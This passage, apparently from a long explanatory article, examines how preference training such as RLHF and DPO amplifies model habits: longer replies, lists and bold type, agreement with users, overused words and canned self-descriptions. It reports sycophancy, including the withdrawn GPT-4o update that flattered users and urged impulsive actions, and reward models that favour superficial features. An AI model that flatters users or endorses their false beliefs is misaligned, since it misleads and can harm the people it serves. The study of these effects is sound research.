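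Under the formula, rankings also can't add a style that the starting model never uses, because zero times any factor is still zero. Similarly, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the change in how often a model agrees with the user depends on the share of the starting model's replies that agree multiplied by the share that don't. The change therefore almost vanishes when the starting model nearly always agrees or nearly always doesn't. Pretraining and demonstrations thus determine which habits rankings can enlarge.

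Developers can't avoid this effect by switching to DPO, which has the same optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* rearranges the formula for that optimum to express the reward as β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a term that is the same for every reply to a prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the chance that A beats B depends only on the new and old models' probabilities. DPO adjusts the new model until those chances fit the rankings. To fit a 52.4% preference with β at 0.05, it has to raise the odds of the favoured style by the same factor of 6.8.

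### Length

Researchers had noticed by 2020 that RLHF made replies longer, but most treated the extra length as a side effect of the algorithm. Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer replies. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for RLHF, on three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people had compared long answers to general questions. Stack ranked technical answers by their votes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a model had written both replies in each comparison, following instructions to be more helpful in one and less helpful in the other.

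| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer reply was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward increase not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To get the last row, the team sorted replies by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so almost all of the gain in reward came from longer replies. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, perhaps because replies there were already close to the length limit before RLHF.

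Even a reward model that had learned WebGPT's imbalance exactly could have had a large effect. If we treat length as a choice between a short and a long version of an otherwise equal reply, a 55.7% preference for the long version is a reward gap of 0.23. With β at 0.04, that gap multiplies the odds of the long version by about 300. But the reward models had not learned the imbalance exactly. Their scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, which is very strong for data in which the shorter reply won 44% of the time.

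To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confident the reward models were about each training pair. In most pairs, the two replies' scores stayed close, which suggests that the models had trouble learning why annotators preferred one to the other. The scores differed widely mostly in pairs where one reply was clearly longer. When a model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer reply higher although annotators had preferred the shorter one. The models seem to have learned to favor longer replies because that pattern was easy to learn, and then relied on it where it didn't apply.

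The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded replies only for approaching a target length. Judges simulated with OpenAI's models compared the resulting replies with those from the SFT model. Models trained on length alone won 56% of these comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary RLHF, which used a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences, did about as well, winning 58%, 58% and 63%.

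The researchers also sampled eight replies from the SFT model and kept the longest. These were longer than the replies of the model trained on length alone, yet they won only 48% of the comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. The judges were therefore not simply rewarding length, and training on length must have changed something else about the replies. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out padding by repetition, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. These results come from small 2023 models and may not carry over to current ones, but they show that length can be both a crude shortcut and a way to get better replies.

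### Lists and bold type

Annotators can judge a reply by its formatting even faster than by its length, because bold type and bullet points are visible before anyone reads a word. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how much biased data it takes to teach a reward model a preference for formatting. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of model replies rated by GPT-4, and removed the samples that contained the formatting under study. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the preferred reply had a list and the rejected reply was a version of it without the list.

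The researchers measured the effect with 200 test pairs in which the two replies differed only in whether they had a list, and another 200 for bold type. The reward model trained without the added pairs scored the list version higher 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the dataset raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. The original dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any formatting, so 0.7% was at most about 500 pairs.

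The reward model probably learned so quickly because nothing contradicted the new pairs. The formatted reply won in every pair, and the researchers had removed the other examples of that formatting. The Bradley-Terry formula sets no upper limit on the reward for a feature that always wins, so training can keep increasing it. In an ordinary dataset, where lists lose as well as win, the same effect would probably require more than 500 pairs. Still, a contractor's small team could easily write that many, and a reviewer who reads a random sample of the data would see very few of them.

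Zhang and colleagues then trained chat models with these reward models. They began with the chat version of Llama 3 8B, which already used a lot of lists and bold type. DPO increased both with every reward model they tried, including the one trained on data without formatting. In another experiment, they started from an SFT model that used less formatting and compared ordinary DPO with online DPO and PPO. Ordinary DPO learns from one fixed set of replies. In online DPO and PPO, the model keeps writing new replies during training and the reward model scores them.

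The online methods increased the formatting more. After one round with 20,000 prompts, online DPO had reached about the level that ordinary DPO reached with 60,000, and later rounds increased it further. The researchers attribute this to adding a list being easier than improving an answer, so a model that keeps writing new replies keeps gaining from the easier change. The difference between the methods also shows why the optimum that DPO and PPO share is only a rough guide, since how close each gets to it depends on the replies it learns from.

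### Agreement with the user

Rankings can also reward agreeing with the user, even when the user is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined helpfulness rankings that Anthropic had collected from people. The study labelled features of each reply and fitted a statistical model that used them to predict which reply people had preferred. All else being equal, replies that matched the user's beliefs and biases were more likely to win, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthful replies were also more likely to win. The two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong, and their relative strength then affects which reply is rewarded.

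Later work makes the bias look smaller and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalyzed Anthropic's rankings and two other datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and agreement often had its largest advantage where it was appropriate. Some of the apparent reward for flattery was therefore a reward for agreeing with users who were right. This is good evidence that annotators do not always prefer to be told what they want to hear, but it does not rule out amplification, which needs only a small advantage for agreement on prompts where the user is mistaken.

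Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. If training changes the model only slightly, this happens when replies that agree have a higher average reward than replies that correct the user. Under stronger training, a few replies with unusually high rewards can matter more than the average, because exp(r / β) grows steeply with the reward r.

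Agreement can win a majority of annotators' votes and still receive a lower average reward than correction. Suppose agreement wins 55% of the votes in nine pairs of replies to a prompt, but only 10% in a tenth pair, where the agreeing reply is dangerously wrong. In a reward model that fitted these votes exactly, the agreeing reply's reward minus the correcting reply's would be log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20, in each of the nine pairs and log(0.10 / 0.90), or −2.20, in the tenth. The average difference is slightly below zero, so corrections would have the higher average reward. Strong objections to a few bad agreeing replies can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

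Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing replies did on roughly 30–40%.

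They also tested the effect of stronger selection. For each prompt, they sampled several replies from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more replies made the chosen reply more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and more likely to correct the user on the other prompts. The same procedure can therefore make a model more sycophantic about one question and less so about another. This may partly explain why preference training raised sycophancy in only some of Yang and colleagues' comparisons.

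### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

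The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies. In an earlier post, quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The intended personality may also have contributed, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

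Some expert testers warned OpenAI before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was also one of the measures of success. If people reward agreeable replies in training and then judge the finished model by the same standard, the model will look better as it becomes more sycophantic.

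Thumbs-up ratings usually come from the person who asked the question, who may believe a mistake it contains. A contractor rating a reply to someone else's question has less reason to take that person's side. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that letting people rate replies to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models for this reason. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture but doesn't test it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements separating the effect of the new reward from those of the other changes.

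### Whether annotators simply like these features

One could reasonably object that these habits aren't a fault. If people like lists, long answers and a friendly tone, a model that supplies them has learned what people like, which was the purpose of the training. A developer who removed these features might only be imposing a taste for plain prose on people who don't share it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied five features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, vagueness and flattery, which they group under sycophancy. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. A language model then rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and rewrote it again to remove it, so that both versions had been through the same process. For flattery, the questions expressed an opinion. In one published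 example, a plain statement about the benefits of exercise became a reply that began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these decisions with the scores of four open reward models and the choices of three commercial chat models acting as judges. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate differed greatly between features, and these differences help to separate three explanations that the objection combines.

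Some of the preferences that reward models learn reflect what people prefer, including much of their preference for lists. When two replies were otherwise similar, the reward models chose the structured one 89.5% of the time. People mostly preferred the one with a list too, and the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of the pairs. In the reward models' training data, the structured reply was preferred in 65.5% of the pairs where only one reply had structure.

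Rankings are limited evidence of what the chat model should do. An annotator who chooses a list over a paragraph is judging one pair of replies, not asking for a list in every conversation. Nobody in an ordinary ranking task sees the hundredth reply that opens with "Great question!", so the rankings don't measure how tiresome the phrase becomes. The Bradley-Terry model also uses only the total vote. A result of 52.4% could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that 52.4% love the style and the rest strongly dislike it. Both produce a reward gap of 0.096, and with β at 0.05 both take the style from 10% of replies to 43%. In the second case, nearly half of users get far more of something they dislike.

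Other preferences may be shortcuts that hurried judges use. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Jargon could work this way. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two replies contained jargon, annotators preferred that reply 54.4% of the time. When Bharadwaj and colleagues made jargon the main difference between two replies, people favoured it less. The researchers think that isolating a feature makes it easier to notice. Jargon in ordinary data may also tend to come with real expertise, in which case the annotators were correctly rewarding the expertise.

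Asking judges about content first may reduce their use of shortcuts. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately. Zhang and colleagues found less format bias in it than in datasets based on a single overall judgement. Preferred replies in UltraFeedback were 13% longer on average than rejected ones, compared with 36% in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gave only an overall verdict. The two datasets also contain different replies, so the questions asked may explain only part of the difference. None of these teams ran the most direct test, which would have people judge the same pairs with and without time pressure.

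Finally, reward models have some preferences that annotators don't share. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, people slightly disfavoured responses with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36). These figures come from only 100 pairs per feature, all single exchanges in English, and three votes per pair leave some noise. But noisy votes alone would not explain why the two correlations have opposite signs.

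Reward models made similar errors in the experiments on length and formatting. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the RLCD dataset until longer replies had no advantage, yet the correlation between length and reward only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained on data without any bold type still scored bold replies higher 57.5% of the time. It may have inherited this preference from the chat model it was built on, which formatted its replies heavily.

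Flattery is harder to classify, and the result depends on the judge. People chose the flattering version about half the time. The reward models chose it at a similar overall rate but often disagreed with people about individual pairs. The chat models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 favoured emojis and links but people did not.

When such a model replaces the annotator, its errors are built into the labels. A reward model trained on those labels could fit them perfectly and still favour flattery that people don't want, and checking it against its training data would not reveal the problem. Developers now often use models to choose the preferred reply, as in part of Olmo 3's data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. Newer models may favour flattery less, but a developer can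 find that out only by asking people to judge some of the same pairs.

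## Overused words and sentence patterns, and the training stage that adds them

Overused words have given researchers some of their clearest evidence about how post-training changes a model's writing, because a computer can count words, whereas recognizing flattery takes judgment. The best-known case is "delve". In 2020, "delves" appeared about once in every five million words of abstracts in PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. In the first months of 2024, it appeared 68 times as often.

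### The puzzle of "delve"

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tried to identify the words that chat models had spread through scientific writing and explain why the models overused them. They searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts for words that had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024, and set aside those with an obvious cause, such as "omicron". They also had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. They kept a word only if it was significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. This excluded "mash", which had become ten times as common in PubMed but which ChatGPT didn't overuse. Twenty-one words remained, including "delve", "intricate", "showcasing" and "underscores".

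The 21 words appeared far more often in ChatGPT's output than in news stories, Wikipedia articles and research preprints, which suggests that pretraining text was not the source of the overuse. This evidence is indirect, since outsiders don't know exactly which text OpenAI used for pretraining.

The researchers also measured how uncertain two versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B were about the words of an abstract. The base version was slightly more uncertain on ChatGPT's abstracts than on the human originals (1.633 against 1.616). The chat version was clearly less uncertain on ChatGPT's (0.886 against 1.051). Post-training apparently moved Llama toward ChatGPT's kind of writing. This doesn't show that the 21 words caused the difference, because the two sets of abstracts differed in many other ways.

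To test the effect of human rankings, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts written by ChatGPT, one with the listed words and one without. In the 607 ratings left after exclusions, people slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be chance. In half of the pairs, "delve" appeared in the first sentence of one abstract, and people significantly preferred the other. In the remaining pairs, they slightly preferred the abstracts with the overused words, but that could also be chance.

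Some participants may already have learned to recognize "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT. The abstracts also differed in quality, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to include words that didn't always fit. For example, an abstract that makes no comparison gets worse when it has to include "surpasses". The study therefore did not establish whether annotators' preferences had produced the habit.

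### Llama before and after post-training

In their 2025 study, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of another Meta model, Llama 3.2 3B. They cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had each version continue from the first half, which gave them more than two million words from each. The table shows some of the words whose use increased most.

| Word | Base version, per million words | Chat version, per million words | Increase |
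|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,342% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,193% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,590% |

The percentages are less reliable than they look, because a rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in everything the base version wrote, and one more would have changed the percentage a great deal. "Radar" is probably on the list by accident. Several of the sampled abstracts discussed radar, and the chat version kept using the word in its continuations while the base version didn't. But the general pattern does not depend on a few rare words. The chat version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

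The researchers then tested whether people prefer text with more of these words, this time without forcing any word into an abstract. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had the chat version write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They threw out every new abstract containing one of the 21 best-known "AI words", which participants might have recognized. They scored each remaining abstract by how much its words had increased in frequency between the base and chat versions of Llama. The final test used 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length with the largest differences in score.

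Developers often hire annotators in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries there where English is widely used. About 90% lived in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Many failed attention checks or answered implausibly fast, and removing them left 4,039 ratings. These ratings showed the slight preference for overused words mentioned earlier, 52.4% to 47.6%. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, according to a chi-square test.

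The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The chi-square test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant could contribute up to 20. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same estimate, 0.524, which they report as highly significant, but they tested it against zero rather than 0.5, the score expected if people chose at random. The standard error implied by their figures is about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above chance, short of the usual threshold of about 2. The preference may well be real, and a preference of that size can grow a lot in training, but these ratings alone don't firmly establish it.

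The preference reversed when the version with more overused words contained "nuanced". That version won only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The averages imply that about 8 of the 30 pairs contained the word. This doesn't fit the theory well, because "nuanced" had the largest increase of any word, yet people seemed to dislike it. Juzek and Ward suggest that it stood out to participants, as "delve" may have done earlier. If so, annotators who ranked replies before the word became notorious could have liked it, and a later experiment can't measure what they preferred then. The researchers had not planned to analyze this word separately, and they say the explanation needs more data.

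### A measure that takes the base model into account

Both studies relied on people to choose or filter words. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) replaced this step with two measures and applied them to six families of open models: Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi. The base and chat versions of each model continued the first halves of 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021. The researchers took a stretch of 50 words and punctuation marks from each continuation and counted each distinct word in it once, which prevents a few repetitive texts from distorting the result.

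A word's Lexical Alignment Score is the share of a model's stretches of text that contain the word minus the share of human stretches that contain it. If a word appears in 18% of the model's stretches and 10% of the human ones, its score is 0.08. A negative score means the model underuses the word.

The Triangulated Preference Shift estimates how much of the overuse appeared after the base model. Write H, B and C for the shares in human, base-model and chat-model text:

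> shift = min(C − H, C − B) − max(0, B − H)

In the researchers' example, a word appears in 10% of the human-written stretches of text, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the chat model's. The chat model's share is 0.10 above the human share and 0.08 above the base model's. The formula takes the smaller difference, 0.08, and subtracts 0.02, the amount by which the base model's share exceeds the human share, which gives a shift of 0.06. If the base model's share had been 18%, the shift would be 0.02 − 0.08, or −0.06, because most of the overuse would have been there before post-training.

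The chat models overused "furthermore" by 0.077 on average. The shift for that word was 0.075, so nearly all the overuse appeared during post-training. The chat models also overused "suggest" by 0.093, but the base models had already overused it by 0.096. Someone who looked only at the chat models would probably have attributed the overuse of both words to post-training.

Juzek and colleagues also combined the scores of all words into one measure of distance from human usage. In five of the six families, the chat model was closer to human usage than its base model. When the researchers counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the chat model was closer in just two families, by a smaller margin, and farther away in the other four. Post-training seems to correct some habits of base models, such as overusing "be" and "that", while adding a distinctive vocabulary.

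The measures also favour common words. At 51 occurrences per million words, "nuanced" would appear in roughly one stretch in 400, so its Lexical Alignment Score could not exceed about 0.003, while "these" scored 0.162. Juzek and colleagues acknowledge that ratios would better detect rare words whose use has multiplied, the ones readers tend to complain about.

A more serious weakness is that the Triangulated Preference Shift, despite its name, cannot isolate preference training. It compares a base model with a finished chat model, so the result includes the effects of every training stage between them, including SFT. Juzek and Ward made the same comparison in 2025 and argued that SFT was not known to cause overused words. But if the SFT demonstrations, many of them written by chat models, overuse "furthermore", the model can learn to overuse it before anyone ranks a reply.

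### "Not X, but Y" at each training stage

Comparing intermediate checkpoints can separate the effects of the training stages. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y*, meaning "not X, but Y". Readers of English complain about its counterpart, "it's not X, it's Y", as a hallmark of chatbot writing.

The "not X, but Y" construction is an ordinary way to correct a mistake. If someone reports that a faster processor hasn't sped up their computer, "The bottleneck is not the processor, but the disk" is a useful answer. If nobody has mentioned the processor, the same sentence rejects an idea that nobody held. Peng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 sort 307 uses by five commercial models according to whether the context called for a correction, and then audited the labels. They judged 45.9% of the uses to be needed, 52.8% to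 be correct but unneeded, and four to be wrong. Of 33 human uses, a third were unneeded.

The five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. These multiples are rough because the human figure is based on 38 occurrences in answers to different prompts.

To find out when the habit arises, the researchers gave the same 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints from five families of open models. In all five families, the construction was more frequent in the SFT model than in the base model. It became more frequent again after DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with checkpoints from that stage.

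In the preference data for those two models, preferred replies also contained the construction more often than rejected ones, by 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2. So when only one reply in a pair contained it, that reply was preferred at least 53% of the time in Tülu 3's data and about 56% in OLMo 2's. These preferences are small, similar in size to the one Juzek and Ward measured for words.

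Both stages therefore appear to add to the habit, at least in these models. But the evidence is observational. Peng and colleagues did not retrain a model on the same data with the construction removed, so another property of the preferred replies could have caused the increase.

The open models also don't overuse the construction that readers complain about. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 times for people and between 2.4 and 8.7 times for the commercial models. SFT and DPO raised the rate in the open models but mostly left it below the human one. Something else must account for the much higher rates in commercial models, and outsiders can't inspect those models' checkpoints to find it.

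Reward models may be one source of the overused "not X, but Y" pattern. Peng and colleagues took uses that the context didn't require and changed them to "Y, not X". Excluding ties, three of five public reward models scored the original higher in 68–77% of comparisons. A fourth scored the original higher slightly more often than not, and the fifth more often scored the reversed version higher.

Chat models acting as judges were no better at detecting unnecessary corrections. In one reply about Lionel Messi's World Cup victory, the model wrote that his title was "not because he finally won", but because he had achieved redemption after two decades of effort. Nobody had suggested that the title was only a win, and a team does get the title by winning. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it read smoothly and passionately. Claude Sonnet 5.5 generally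 preferred replies with an unneeded "not X but Y" correction to versions that kept only Y, and GPT-6.1 Sol had a very slight preference for them. For both models, the preference was about as strong when the correction was unneeded as when it was useful.

### Whose taste the models learned

If rankings favour certain words, the annotators' own variety of English may be one reason. A 2024 column by Alex Hern in the *Guardian* connected "delve" with the English of African annotators, particularly Nigerian English. On this view, the word sounds odd to many readers in Britain or the United States only because it is less common in their own English.

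Juzek and Ward looked for support in the International Corpus of English, which collects samples from many national varieties, but found no variety in which their 21 words were especially common. However, most of the samples contain only about a million words. In the PubMed abstracts of 2020, all forms of "delve" together appeared about once per million words. At that rate, a sample might contain the word once or not at all, so only a large difference between countries would be detectable. The check is more informative for "intricate", which was about six times as common.

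The 2025 experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Its mostly African participants slightly favoured the overused words, but Juzek and Ward recruited no comparison group in Europe or North America, which might have shown the same preference. A general explanation based on dialect also has trouble with "not X, but Y", because models overuse it in Mandarin too, and African English can't easily explain that.

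Age could matter instead, since annotators tend to be young and almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Chat models may have sped up a change that younger writers had begun. Or hurried annotators may take certain words as a sign of quality, the shortcut described earlier. Juzek and Ward paid their participants an average of $15 an hour and excluded the least attentive, so if haste causes the preference, their 52.4% probably understates it among real annotators.

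Pretraining text also supplies part of the vocabulary, as "suggest" shows. Juzek and colleagues think the models exaggerate wording that was already typical of science. Annotators could still contribute by favouring the most scientific-sounding of several replies. Hurried reading seems the most plausible of the proposed causes, because it doesn't depend on where annotators live and could apply to any language. But nobody has yet tested it against the others, and the dialect explanation has little evidence beyond the workers' location.

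### Sentences that are hard to read

Some newer habits may have nothing to do with annotators' taste. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected model conversations and examined examples of constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading.

| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| A noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
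| A thing that acts like a person or an animal | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |
| Several nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| A clause with "that" or "which" left out | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" |

The researchers compared text from nine recent models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6, with film subtitles, posts on a programming site and student essays. All nine used more rare word combinations than people did, and more often described inanimate things with verbs that normally describe living ones. Most also strung more nouns together.

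For a second comparison, the researchers machine-translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. The originals usually contained more of the difficult constructions than the translations did. Human text might show some of this difference too, because machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. This is less of a problem when comparing related models. Within the Olmo 3 family, the difference was small or absent for the base model, larger for the chat model, and as large for the reasoning model as for the commercial models.

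Clark and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In this training, no reader has to understand the text, and long outputs take more compute. Training on human preferences is a less likely cause because it tends to make replies longer.

They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. They trained it to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, with a reward that fell as the sentences got longer. Each description allowed a longer and a shorter wording, such as a clause with or without an optional "that". Without a second penalty for moving away from the starting model, any length penalty they tried made the model choose the shorter wording almost every time. With the second penalty, the shift was more gradual. The model also began to leave out "that" in constructions it had not been trained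 on. But of four unrelated kinds of wording, only the choice between forms like "the roof of the house" and "the house's roof" changed, and only without the second penalty.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar even when no one asks for a terse style. It is unknown whether developers of large commercial models apply enough length pressure to explain their models' prose. The trend can also reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 had lower rates of difficult constructions than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

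A text with dense sentences isn't necessarily slower to read overall. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 human articles with language-model rewrites that kept as much of the content as possible. The rewrites had a higher predicted reading time per word, but they were shorter, so their predicted total reading time was slightly lower. Neither this result nor the counts of difficult constructions measures how well people understood the texts.

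### What recent models overuse

The em dash was once the most widely known sign of AI writing, but recent models no longer overuse it. In *AI Tells*, Druck (2026) compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles on the same topics by nine models. Graphite, the marketing firm behind the study, sells search-optimization services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But it has published the articles and counts so others can check them.

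| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 88% below the human rate | Near the human rate | Much lower than the human rate |
| Score for mannered prose | 1.2 times the human score | About 2.5 times | About 2.5 times |
| A pattern typical of the model | Corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just", 12 times the human rate | "Less like a … and more like", about 105 times | Intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly", 13 times |

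Astra also used a group of well-known AI words, including "delve", 29% less often than people did, but its overall vocabulary was further from human writing than that of GPT-4.1, a much older model. Druck found about 3,700 overused words and phrases in Astra's articles, slightly more than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and only 45% of the combined list appeared in both. For example, Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, which used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. The Claude models' vocabulary instead moved closer to human writing between Opus 4 and Opus 5.

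A reader who relies on em dashes would therefore miss most of Astra's habits, and a list of those habits would work poorly on Claude. In Druck's data, 65% of the overused expressions belonged to a single developer's models.

Large multiples need the same caution as the increase in "nuanced". People seldom write "less like a … and more like", so a model can reach 105 times the human rate without using it in every article. The category of corrective phrases is also broad. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) points out that it includes "does not", and that writers have many legitimate uses for contrast. Legitimate uses alone probably can't explain a rate twelve times the human one, but the count doesn't show which of Astra's contrasts were unnecessary.

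*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for. A count can therefore only identify candidates, which someone must then read in context, as Peng and colleagues did for a few hundred sentences. In a review of evidence up to 1 October 2026, Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of the newest models. Much of their evidence came from users' posts, including a complaint that Astra's prose was dense and tiring to read, and praise for Opus 5.5's clearer writing. Few posts included the full prompts and replies, so others can't check most of them.

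## Canned self-descriptions

Chat models have stock sentences for describing themselves. The best-known begins "As an AI language model" and usually goes on to deny that the model has opinions, feelings or a body. Others name the model and its maker. In the best-documented cases, developers had asked for these sentences with written rules and sample answers, though a reader could easily mistake them for the result of a model examining itself.

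### Rules against sounding human

The most detailed public example is Sparrow, a research chatbot from the AI company DeepMind. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Four of them concern self-anthropomorphism, meaning a machine presenting itself as a person.

| What the rule forbids | Ratings collected | Ratings that found a violation |
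|---|---|---|
| Claiming preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs | 4,302 | 41% |
| Pretending to have a human identity or life history | 2,476 | 33% |
| Pretending to have a body | 2,571 | 30% |
| Building a relationship with the user | 2,555 | 28% |

Most of these ratings came from conversations in which an annotator saw one rule and tried to get the model to break it. The percentages therefore measure how often the models broke a rule under this pressure. The models broke these four rules more often than any others. The four also account for about 43% of all the rule ratings, partly because the team collected fewer ratings on rules about more harmful content, such as threats.

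The team trained a reward model on the ratings to estimate whether a conversation breaks a given rule. They then used reinforcement learning to reward Sparrow for following the rules and for giving replies that annotators preferred. When annotators tried to make the finished model break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations across all rules.

Glaese and colleagues made the four rules because people may rely too heavily on a system that seems human, or use it unsafely. They also point out that a claim to have a body is incorrect. But they banned claims of feelings as a precaution to protect users, not because of any finding about Sparrow's inner states.

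The team supplied wording for the rule in a sample conversation that it placed before each real one. In the sample, Sparrow twice denies more than the user asks about. When the user asks who its father is, Sparrow says it has no family and no body, and when the user asks whether it can feel emotions, it says it has no emotions or opinions.

In the sample dialogue for the version of Sparrow that could search the web, the user asks why "you think" the Nobel Prize is so prestigious. Although the question is about the prize, the answer begins, "I do not have personal opinions as I'm just a computer program", before giving an explanation from BBC News. So DeepMind's researchers wrote an irrelevant disclaimer into an answer that the model was supposed to follow. They were also inconsistent. In the sample dialogue for the version without search, Sparrow calls itself a genius and says it is "particularly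 proud" of its creativity, which seems to conflict with a rule against claiming feelings.

The team evidently expected the sample answers to affect Sparrow's behavior. It wrote a "less safe" sample conversation, without the questions about Sparrow's father, emotions and political opinions, to make it easier for annotators to provoke violations.

Other developers discouraged opinions in less detail. OpenAI's evaluation form for InstructGPT had a box for replies that expressed an opinion, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* told volunteers to leave opinions out unless the user had specifically asked for them. An annotator who has to avoid giving an opinion needs to offer the user a reason, and being an AI works as a reason for any question. Many of these sentences may have begun that way, though the published guidelines aren't enough to confirm it.

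### Fixed answers about the model's identity

A model can't learn its own name from pretraining text written before the name existed, so developers who want a correct answer to "Who made you?" usually have to add one.

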